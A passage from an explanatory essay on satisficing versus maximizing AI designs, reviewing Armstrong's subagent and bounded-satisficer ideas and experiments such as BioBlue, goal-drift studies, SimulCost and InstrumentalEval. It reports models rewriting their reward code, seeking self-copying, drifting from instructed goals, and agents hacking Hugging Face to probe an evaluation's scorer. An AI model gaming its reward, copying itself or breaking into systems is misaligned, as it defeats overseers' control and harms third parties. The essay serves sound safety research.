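A designer could add the rule "do not build a maximizer", but the obvious readings of it forbid too much. If it forbids any program that compares options and takes the best, the hospital's system can't use a route planner to find the shortest way for an ambulance. If it forbids anything whose behavior someone could describe as maximizing a function, it forbids everything. The designer wants to forbid only powerful maximizers with a wide range of action, and would need a measure of power and range that a capable system couldn't get around.

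Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes how maximizing can enter a mild system in many small ways. Even a thermostat forces one part of its surroundings toward a particular state. Within a system's own reasoning, taking the highest-ranked solution is often as easy as taking a random good one. Limiting the system to fixed procedures known not to maximize would prevent this, but only if it also never built anything more complicated than a pocket calculator. *Mild optimization* would allow a mild system to build an equally mild helper, which again requires some way of measuring mildness.

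Banning helpers altogether runs into a similar difficulty. In *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015), Armstrong calls a helper a "subagent" and asks whether the term covers a company, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code that run on different computers and occasionally communicate. Water running through a pile of rocks could be a work of art or a slow computer. The best definition he had found was something that plans and reacts, for instance by deflecting a meteor headed for Earth. But an AI system under a ban that used this definition could build helpers programmed not to react in whatever way the definition specified.

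Armstrong (2016), in *Tackling the subagent problem*, tried to measure how much information a helper processes. He imagined a paperclip behind one of 100 doors, where opening any door seals the others forever. The agent has to go to sleep before an announcement gives the paperclip's location, so it sends a robot. A robot that picks a door at random succeeds 1 percent of the time, while one that listens to the announcement and acts on it always succeeds. This difference shows that the second robot is processing information. Adding a guard makes the success rate harder to interpret, because a robot with a neutron bomb can get past him with hardly any thought, while an unarmed one would have to persuade or trick him. Armstrong suspected that the approach would fail without additions.

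He also considered ways to limit helpers. Restricting a system to a fixed list of outputs might prevent it from creating any. Other methods would keep helpers from having much influence, or keep their goals in line with the original system's so that they all shut down together. Each limit depends on an exact definition. For example, if a rule requires the system to have little influence on the world if it dies, the system has a reason to build powerful helpers that would carefully reverse their influence if it died. One commenter thought it would be much harder to stop a superintelligent system from building helpers than to design one that had nothing to gain by building them, and Armstrong suspected the same.

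Arbital notes that quantilizers are less prone than satisficers to become or build a maximizer. If plans for building a dangerous maximizer are rare enough in the base distribution, a quantilizer will seldom choose one, however well they score, while a satisficer has no such limit. But if the base distribution came from the habits of software engineers, who often write programs that search for the best solution, plans to build some kinds of maximizing helper would be common.

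### A ceiling as well as a floor

In 2017 Armstrong described agents that have a reason not to become maximizers. The "doubly bounded satisficer" in *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* follows the band rule, so it must keep the expected value of U between a floor and a ceiling. Suppose the hospital's system had a floor of 6 and a ceiling of 8. Turning itself into a maximizer of the proxy would give an expected score of 10, which is above the ceiling, so the system would reject the change.

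Without uncertainty, such an agent could still become a maximizer of a different function that gives 1 to every result inside the band and 0 to the rest. Armstrong therefore added uncertainty. Suppose the agent will see two numbers, each drawn at random between 0 and 1, and will receive whichever it picks. Picking at random gives an average of 1/2, and always picking the higher number gives 2/3. The agent can pick at random if it has a narrow band around 1/2, but it has to act almost exactly like a maximizer if the narrow band is around 2/3.

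For other bands, the agent can use a mixed rule. It picks the higher number if both are above 1/2, and otherwise picks at random. *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* gives the average as 19/48, but this is a slip. When both numbers are above 1/2, the higher one averages 5/6, so the overall average is

1/4 × 5/6 + 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 25/48.

The rule meets the standard with a narrow band around 25/48. Armstrong's point still holds after this correction, because no natural utility function describes this way of choosing.

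A day later he published a sharper example in *Agents that don't become maximisers*. Three actions give a utility of 0, 5 and 10, and the agent's expected utility must be between 4 and 6. One action is removed at random, and the agent chooses between the other two. If it decides beforehand to choose 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, its preferences are circular, but its expected utility is (0 + 5 + 10) / 3 = 5, which is within the range. An agent that followed any of the six possible rankings without ties would average 1.67, 3.33, 6.67 or 8.33, all outside the range.

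A ranking with a tie works here. The agent can put 5 first and toss a coin between 0 and 10, which averages 5 for every pair. Armstrong mentions this policy and calls it an accident of the numbers. If the actions give 0, 4 and 11 instead, the agent may be left with 0 and 4, and can then get at most 4. So it has a reason to rewrite itself before the removal to follow the circular rule, which averages 5, and in this case the self-modification leads away from maximizing.

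These examples refute the claim that every agent able to rewrite itself will become an expected-utility maximizer, but they don't provide a stable or safe design. In the comments, Armstrong called the agent highly unstable and said he expected that it would usually turn into something else very quickly.

A ceiling on the average also allows extreme actions, as the coin toss between plans A and F showed. The hospital's system could even toss a coin, become a maximizer on heads and choose plan B on tails, because this gamble's expected score of 7 would be inside the band. For this reason, Armstrong admitted that the design isn't really any better than a satisficer.

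The agent may also have a reason to stay ignorant. Suppose it needs its confidence in some claim to be between 40 and 60 percent, and a video would show whether the claim is true. If its confidence is already in that range, it should avoid watching. If its confidence is 30 percent, it might ask an unreliable witness to watch the video and give a vague account. That could give it a 20 percent chance of reaching 50 percent confidence and an 80 percent chance of falling to 25 percent. The average is still 30 percent, as it must be for an agent that reasons correctly, but the agent now has some chance of ending up in the range it needs.

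In the table below, rewriting means becoming a maximizer of the uncapped objective.

| Version of satisficing | Reason to rewrite itself | Permission to do so | Reason to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First acceptable | Only if its present rule would miss the threshold and a maximizer would meet it | Yes, if a maximizer would meet the threshold; it rewrites itself if that option comes up first | None |
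| Random acceptable | Same as for first acceptable | Yes, on the same condition; the chance depends on how many other options are acceptable | None |
| Expected level | Yes in cases like the game show, unless it chooses whole strategies in advance | Yes, whenever a maximizer's expected result meets the threshold | None |
| Capped utility | None in the game show; elsewhere only if the uncapped maximizer would achieve more capped utility | Only if the uncapped maximizer would do at least as well by the capped standard | Yes, if the uncapped maximizer would risk falling below the cap to get more |
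| Band | Only if its present rule would miss the band and a maximizer would land inside it | Only if a maximizer's expected result is inside the band | Yes, if a maximizer's expected result would be above the ceiling |

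## What tests of trained AI systems show

The agents in the previous section come with a known decision rule, but nobody writes such a rule into a language model. Developers train the model and then infer from its behavior which rule it follows, if any. The training process is an improver, but the finished network might be an improver, a maximizer, a satisficer or none of these. Hägele and colleagues say that language models aren't optimizers before reinforcement learning, and that developers have to train them to act as optimizers.

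### Whether trained models seek reward

Alexander Turner, who had earlier proved theorems about power-seeking, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a network trained by reinforcement learning doesn't have to represent the reward or try to raise it, though people often describe it as doing so. In the usual methods, the reward sets how strongly a training step reinforces what the network has just done.

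Suppose the hospital trains its system with the proxy score as the reward, and the system tries only plans A to D during training. The 10 points that F would have earned never affect its weights. The system may learn to choose D very reliably without acquiring any tendency to look for F. A reward maximizer, by contrast, would choose F as soon as it learned that F was available.

Some systems do use reward when they decide what to do. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learns to predict rewards and searches for moves that lead to high ones. Language models can also learn to act on their reward if doing so has been rewarded before. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded various kinds of cheating, starting with flattery. On a new task, the resulting models in rare cases rewrote the code that computed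 their own reward, although nobody had trained them to do that. A model that raises its score by cheating won't necessarily seek the highest score it could get. But the result does mean that Turner's argument can't rule out reward-seeking, since it shows only that a system trained with reward won't necessarily seek it.

### Rewards for passing a test

Training could push a model toward maximizing even if the model never represents its reward, because training reinforces whatever behavior scores higher. How far it pushes depends on the kind of reward.

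In one common training method, a language model makes several attempts at a task. Training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average and discourages the others. Suppose the reward is the proxy score and four attempts produce plans C, C, D and F. The average is 7.5, so C scores 1.5 below it and F scores 2.5 above it. As long as the system sometimes tries a higher-scoring plan, training keeps shifting it toward such plans until it always chooses F.

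Now suppose that any plan scoring at least 6 earns a reward of 1 and any other plan earns 0. The same four attempts all earn 1, equal to their average, so training does not favor F over C. If C fails one time in 100 and F one time in 1,000, F has a slight advantage. But four attempts at C will all succeed about 96 percent of the time, so the difference seldom affects training.

This restraint disappears if the system can't tell where the pass mark is. Suppose it trains on many tasks, each with a pass mark that is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. A plan that scores 6 then passes 60 percent of the time, a plan that scores 9 passes 90 percent of the time, and F always passes. The average reward is a tenth of the proxy score, so training favors F just as it would if the reward were the score itself. A model that writes code for hidden tests is in a similar position, since extra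 effort can raise its chance of passing even when the code is already good enough.

### Limits that models failed to keep

A few experiments have looked at whether language models respect limits. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, on simple tasks in which more is not always better. Each model did ten runs of each task, with 100 steps per run. At every step the model read a few numbers, including the rewards for its last action, and replied with one or two whole numbers.

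There were four tasks:

- *Sustainability*: harvest potatoes from a stock that regrows faster when more potatoes are left.
- *One bodily quantity*: keep a quantity near its target by eating, while random changes push it up and down.
- *Two bodily quantities*: do the same for two independent quantities at once.
- *Balancing*: divide up to ten units of harvest per step between two goods, each of which earns less reward the more of it the model already has.

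Both models largely succeeded when they had one bodily quantity to manage. On the sustainability task, Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much and slowed the regrowth, while GPT-4o mini let the stock fill up and then harvested too little. In one run, GPT-4o mini settled into taking 2, 3 and 4 potatoes in rotation, though the stock stayed at its limit of 20 and could have supported larger harvests.

The severe failures occurred in the tasks with two objectives. In one run with two bodily quantities, GPT-4o mini kept both near their targets for about 40 steps. It then began to increase the second too much, and that quantity was 27 points too high by step 50 and 227 by the end. In another run the excess reached almost 11,000. The rewards in this task fell once a quantity was too far from its target, so the model was losing reward by continuing.

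In one run of the balancing task, Claude 3.5 Haiku started by harvesting some of each good, but from step 11 it took ten units of the first and none of the second at every step. It ended with 1,076 units of the first and 154 of the second. If the total reward for each good grew with the logarithm of the amount, another unit of the second good would by then have been worth seven times as much as another unit of the first.

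Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that the models behave competently for a while, then drift into behaving like runaway optimizers. How long this takes varies a lot. In one of the balancing runs they include, GPT-4o mini divided its harvest equally only on the first step, and by the sixth it was putting everything into one good.

*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, doesn't report how often the models failed. In a blog post about the work, they say that some runs went well to the end, and they defend looking at individual runs instead of averages because one run may pile up the first good and another the second, making the average look balanced. That is a good reason not to average the harvests, but they could still have counted the failed runs. Ten runs would give only a rough figure. If five failed, the true failure rate could plausibly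 be anywhere from about 19 to 81 percent.

The post also says that models usually don't recover once they have gone wrong. In the task with two bodily quantities, recovery was partly outside the models' control. A model could add to a quantity but not subtract from it, so after overshooting it could only stop eating and wait for random changes to bring the quantity down. With an excess of 11,000 and random changes of at most a few points per step, a model could not have recovered even if it had behaved perfectly from then on.

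### A maximizer or a pattern of numbers?

The details of the run that reached 11,000 fit the continuation of a number sequence better than runaway maximization, though this is the run that looks most like runaway maximization. From step 31 the model added 15 to the second quantity, then 20, 25, 30 and 35, and it kept raising the amount by five until it reached 325 at step 99. When it paused to add to the first quantity, it later resumed the sequence at the next number. The supply was unlimited and the model could name any whole number, so a system maximizing the quantity would have had no reason to take 15 when it could take a million.

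The model also kept regulating the first quantity as instructed, even when the other was almost 11,000 too high. At the end of step 99, the first quantity was 6 below its target, and the model's last action added exactly 6 to it.

Both balancing runs described above follow a similar pattern. GPT-4o mini divided its ten units 5–5, 4–6, 3–7, 2–8, 1–9 and 0–10, and then repeated 0–10 until the end. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved toward 10–0 one unit at a time, with a short pause at 9–1. Language models predict how a text continues, and these sequences are easy to continue. When the numbers reach the limit of what the task allows, the easiest continuation is to repeat the last pair. The model then puts all its units into one good, as we would expect of a maximizer that cared only about that good.

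Pihlakas and Kuriakose list repetition of this kind among their possible explanations. The abstract of a later version of *BioBlue* makes it the main hypothesis, but says it is still an open question why runaway behavior appears only with two objectives. Repetition alone can't explain this difference, because the task with one bodily quantity was just as long and repetitive, and GPT-4o mini's 2–3–4 rotation shows that patterns can also form with a single number.

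Neither the simplified format nor the instruction to "optimise for the best rewards" easily explains the differences between the tasks on its own, because all four tasks used both. Either might still matter in combination with two objectives. For instance, replying with two numbers may make it easier to continue an old pattern for one quantity while attending to the other.

Another suggestion is that training has taught models to add objectives linearly, so that an equal gain in one always makes up for a loss in another. This would explain why a model might accept a 10–0 split in the balancing task, but not why it would prefer one, since every division of ten units has the same total if both goods count equally. It also doesn't explain overfeeding, where the extra units earned no reward. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that models fall back on unlimited maximization when uncertain, or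 that long, monotonous tasks shift their internal states, but neither idea predicts steps of exactly five.

An explicit hint that balancing was beneficial improved the results, though some runs still failed. Some of the failures without the hint may therefore have come from a poor understanding of the task.

Rerunning the tasks without showing the models their earlier moves would be a fairly easy way to distinguish repetition from the other explanations. The models didn't need that history, because each new message gave the current state. If the runaway behavior disappeared, repetition would be the likely cause. If it remained, the case for some built-in tendency to maximize would be much stronger.

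### Drifting to another goal

Research on *goal drift*, in which a model gradually departs from the goal in its instructions, provides separate evidence on repetition. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions set a goal of either high profits or low carbon emissions. The models then received news articles and emails in favor of the other goal, but no order to switch to it.

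They measured each run's drift against a similar run without such pressure. If a model put 80 percent of its budget into suitable companies without pressure and 60 percent with it, its drift was 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, the models' scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. More forceful instructions reduced drift in every model, and the best one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens. Across the models, drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns as the record of past steps got longer.

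In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models. Only GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, still drifted noticeably under this pressure. They then let other models take over the fund after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash carried on in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the goal in the instructions.

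In another test, each model continued from its own record, but with the goal in its instructions reversed. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the version of Sonnet that reasons at length before answering usually adopted it.

These results make the repetition explanation of BioBlue more believable, since a record of past actions can evidently outweigh instructions. They also suggest that newer models might do better on BioBlue's tasks, at least until they inherit a bad record. The comparison has limits, however. Menon and colleagues traced part of the drift in some models to unclear instructions, and a second, emergency-room simulation suggested that the effect of an inherited record depends heavily on the setting.

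Goal drift is a change in what a system pursues, and it can happen without a change in the system's decision rule. A fund manager that moves all its money from clean companies to profitable ones may have been maximizing both times. If it previously accepted any fund with low enough emissions and now accepts any with high enough profits, it was satisficing both times. The runaway runs in BioBlue could mean that the model kept its original goal but lost the limit on it, or that it acquired a new goal of increasing the second quantity, and the logs are consistent with both.

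### Knowing when to stop

In BioBlue, the only penalty for going too far was a lower reward. *SimulCost* (Cao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on tasks where continuing takes a known amount of computation. A physics simulation usually divides space into a grid, and a finer grid gives a more accurate result but takes more computation. The language model had to choose a setting, such as the fineness of the grid, that met a required accuracy with as little computation as possible.

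In the version with repeated attempts, a model could run the simulation up to ten times. After each run it received the difference between its result and a finer one, along with the total computation used so far, and it could stop whenever it judged the result satisfactory. The models met the requirement in 66 to 81 percent of tasks, but they were 1.5 to 2.7 times slower than a simple program that tried settings in order until one was accurate enough.

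Models could produce these figures by stopping before they meet the requirement or by wasting computation on refining an answer that is already adequate. A satisficer with the right threshold would avoid both mistakes. The success rates do show that models often ended without an adequate answer. The tasks were solvable, since Cao and colleagues had removed those that their own search couldn't solve.

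The extra computation is harder to interpret, because a model can use it without searching for the best answer. Suppose computation grows with the cube of the grid's fineness, and a fineness of 100 is enough and takes 1 unit. A program that tries 25, 50 and 100 uses about 1.14 units in total. A model that starts at 150 and stops there uses about 3.4 units, yet it satisficed, because it accepted its first adequate result. To find out whether models kept searching for an optimum, someone would have to count the runs they made after the first adequate one.

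The single-attempt version gives clearer evidence against one kind of maximizing. For most settings, using more computation always improves accuracy, so a model that maximized only accuracy would choose a very fine setting and pass nearly every task involving them. The models passed only 45 to 62 percent overall and 34 to 50 percent when the requirement was strict, so they were not simply making the simulation as accurate as they could.

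SimulCost also reports a result like the repetition in BioBlue. Examples of solved tasks improved the models' first guesses, raising success by 17 to 29 percent, but the models also kept to the settings in the examples and then did worse with repeated attempts.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Perhaps a capable model that goes wrong isn't pursuing anything consistently. Hägele and colleagues, whose toy version of steepest descent appeared in the first section, mainly studied this question. They separate a model's errors into *bias*, which is consistent, and *variance*, which changes from one attempt to the next:

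error = bias² + variance.

Their measure of *incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose a controller should keep a room at 20 degrees. If it always produces 23 degrees, its squared error is 9, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. If it produces 17 and 23 degrees equally often, its average is right and its squared error is still 9, but all of that comes from variance, so its incoherence is 1.

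Hägele and colleagues applied the measure to science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks, and multiple-choice questions about AI safety, generally with at least 30 attempts at each question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, although about as accurate on average, so differences in difficulty between questions don't fully explain the pattern.

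On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors tended to be less coherent, though this trend was noisy. Combining several attempts reduced incoherence, and so did letting the models reason at greater length. Hägele and colleagues expect that future AI failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

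Their measure can't show which decision rule produced an error. A threshold rule that always picks plan C is consistent but isn't a maximizer. A maximizer whose score is capped at 6 is indifferent among C, D, E and F, so it might choose differently each time. A consistent error needn't involve a goal, because a model that has learned something false will repeat it whenever somebody asks.

A set of single-minded runs can also score as incoherent on this measure. Claude 3.5 Haiku's run ended with 1,076 of the first good and 154 of the second. If another run had ended with these amounts reversed, the two would average 615 of each, which is the balanced result. All the error would then be variance, and the incoherence would be 1, although each run concentrated on one good for almost its whole length. Pihlakas and colleagues looked at individual runs because of the same cancellation. So the two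 papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because a model could be unpredictable about which objective it will start pursuing at the expense of the other, and when, but quite consistent after that.

### Tests for instrumental goals

*Evaluating the paperclip maximizer* (He, Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests directly for the behavior that the power-seeking argument predicts. It introduces InstrumentalEval, a set of tests for models trained by reinforcement learning, and reports cases in which a model given the task of making money went on to pursue other aims, such as copying itself.

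*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses the same tests, which fall into six groups, to study OLMo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. "RLVR" means reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check whether an answer is right. The paper compares checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save at different stages of training. This isolates the effect of reinforcement learning better than comparing unrelated models, which also differ in size and training data. The paper treats instrumental convergence as a claim that holds only under some conditions.

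The tests rely on a second language model as judge, which scores each response from 0 to 1 for how far it pursues instrumental goals. A score above the cutoff of 0.5 counts as a case. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* also checks how often two judges agree. The cutoff can hide or exaggerate a change. If training raised every score from 0.1 to 0.45, the reported rate would stay at 0 percent, but if it raised every score from 0.45 to 0.55, the rate would rise from 0 to 100 percent.

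A high rate wouldn't show that a model maximizes, since a satisficer that can't yet meet its standard would behave the same way. The tests would need another stage where the model already has everything the task requires and can either stop or take more.

A real incident raises the same problem. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (August 2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Their task was limited, but that didn't limit the means they used. An agent that wanted the highest possible score could have acted this way, and so could one that wanted only to pass and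 wasn't sure how. The attack therefore can't show which kind of agent these were, or whether they would have stopped once they were sure of passing.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

An experiment can distinguish the senses of "optimizer" only if it varies the threshold, the penalty for continuing, and the room for further gains one at a time. Suppose a system knows the proxy scores of all six of the hospital's plans, works through them in order from A, and loses points for each plan it opens. The maximizer picks the plan with the highest score after penalties. The improver opens the next plan only if that would raise its score after penalties. The satisficer takes the first plan that meets the stated threshold.

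| Condition | Maximizer | Improver | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 6, fee 0.5 | F | F | C |
| Threshold raised to 8 | F | F | D |
| Fee raised to 1.5 | D | D | C |
| E and F removed | D | D | C |
| D's score lowered to 5 | F | C | C |

Each row after the first changes one thing from the first row. Only the satisficer responds to the threshold, while the maximizer and the improver respond to the fee and to the loss of the best plans. The maximizer and the improver differ in the last row, where the improver gets stuck at a local optimum.

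A maximizer whose score is capped at the threshold is harder to detect, because it chooses exactly as the satisficer does in the first four rows. A fee of 2.5 would distinguish the two if the maximizer had to choose some plan. It would choose A, because the fees for opening two more plans would exceed the gain from reaching 6, while the satisficer would still go on to C.

With a language model, the experimenter would also have to run every condition with and without the record of earlier moves, in case the model is only continuing a pattern. SimulCost already has much of what such an experiment needs, including three levels of required accuracy and a known cost for every run. Researchers could start by recording what each model does after its first adequate answer, then vary how much a better answer is worth.
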